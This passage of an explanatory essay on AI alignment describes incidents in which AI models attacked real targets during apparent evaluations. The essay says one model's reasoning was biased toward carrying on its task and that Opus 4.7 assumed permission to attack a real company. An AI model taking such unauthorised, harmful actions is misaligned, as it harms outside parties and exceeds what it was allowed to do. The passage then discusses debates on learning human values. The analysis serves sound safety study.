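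Anthropic attributes the behaviour to "biased reasoning", meaning that the model read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and to "recklessness" in pursuit of its task. It found no goal beyond the task and no evidence that the model knew it was being misleading. This explanation does involve a motive, but an ordinary one, to finish a job. The model had stated the relevant human value correctly, so ignorance of what people want does not explain the attack. Its false belief about where it was played some part, since it stopped when it met plain evidence, but its pull towards the task seems to have helped sustain that belief.

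Anthropic was investigating its own product, and it arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to examine the same incidents. The Next Web put more of the blame on the testing arrangements, describing a problem in the "evaluation supply chain". A properly isolated test would have prevented the harm, but it wouldn't have changed how the model reasoned. The replays also involved only a few models in one kind of task. Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that it had permission to attack.

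### Which claim does the dispute touch?

The dispute has little bearing on the shared-assumptions claim. Neither side denies that a learner needs assumptions to work out what people value, and both accept that language models have picked up many of them. The exception is idealised values, where people would have to agree on what counts as good reflection before anyone could say whether a model had the right answer.

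A model that knows what people value is relevant to the claim about brain-like motivation only if "learning human values" means coming to hold them. A model that can say what people value without acting on it is a counterexample to the claim that one must care about values to describe them. Psychopathic offenders who know the rules are a similar counterexample. Whether a machine needs brain-like drives to care is a separate question, and Byrnes's theory of social instincts bears on it more directly. In the exchange over GPT-4, a commenter called Max H came closest to defending such a requirement. He would readily believe that a complete computer copy of a human brain cared about things, and he doubted that current models did, but he did not think an AI's values would have to be human-like to be real. Yudkowsky and Soares want a machine whose goals are right, and they think nobody knows how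 to build one. They don't ask for it to be brain-like.
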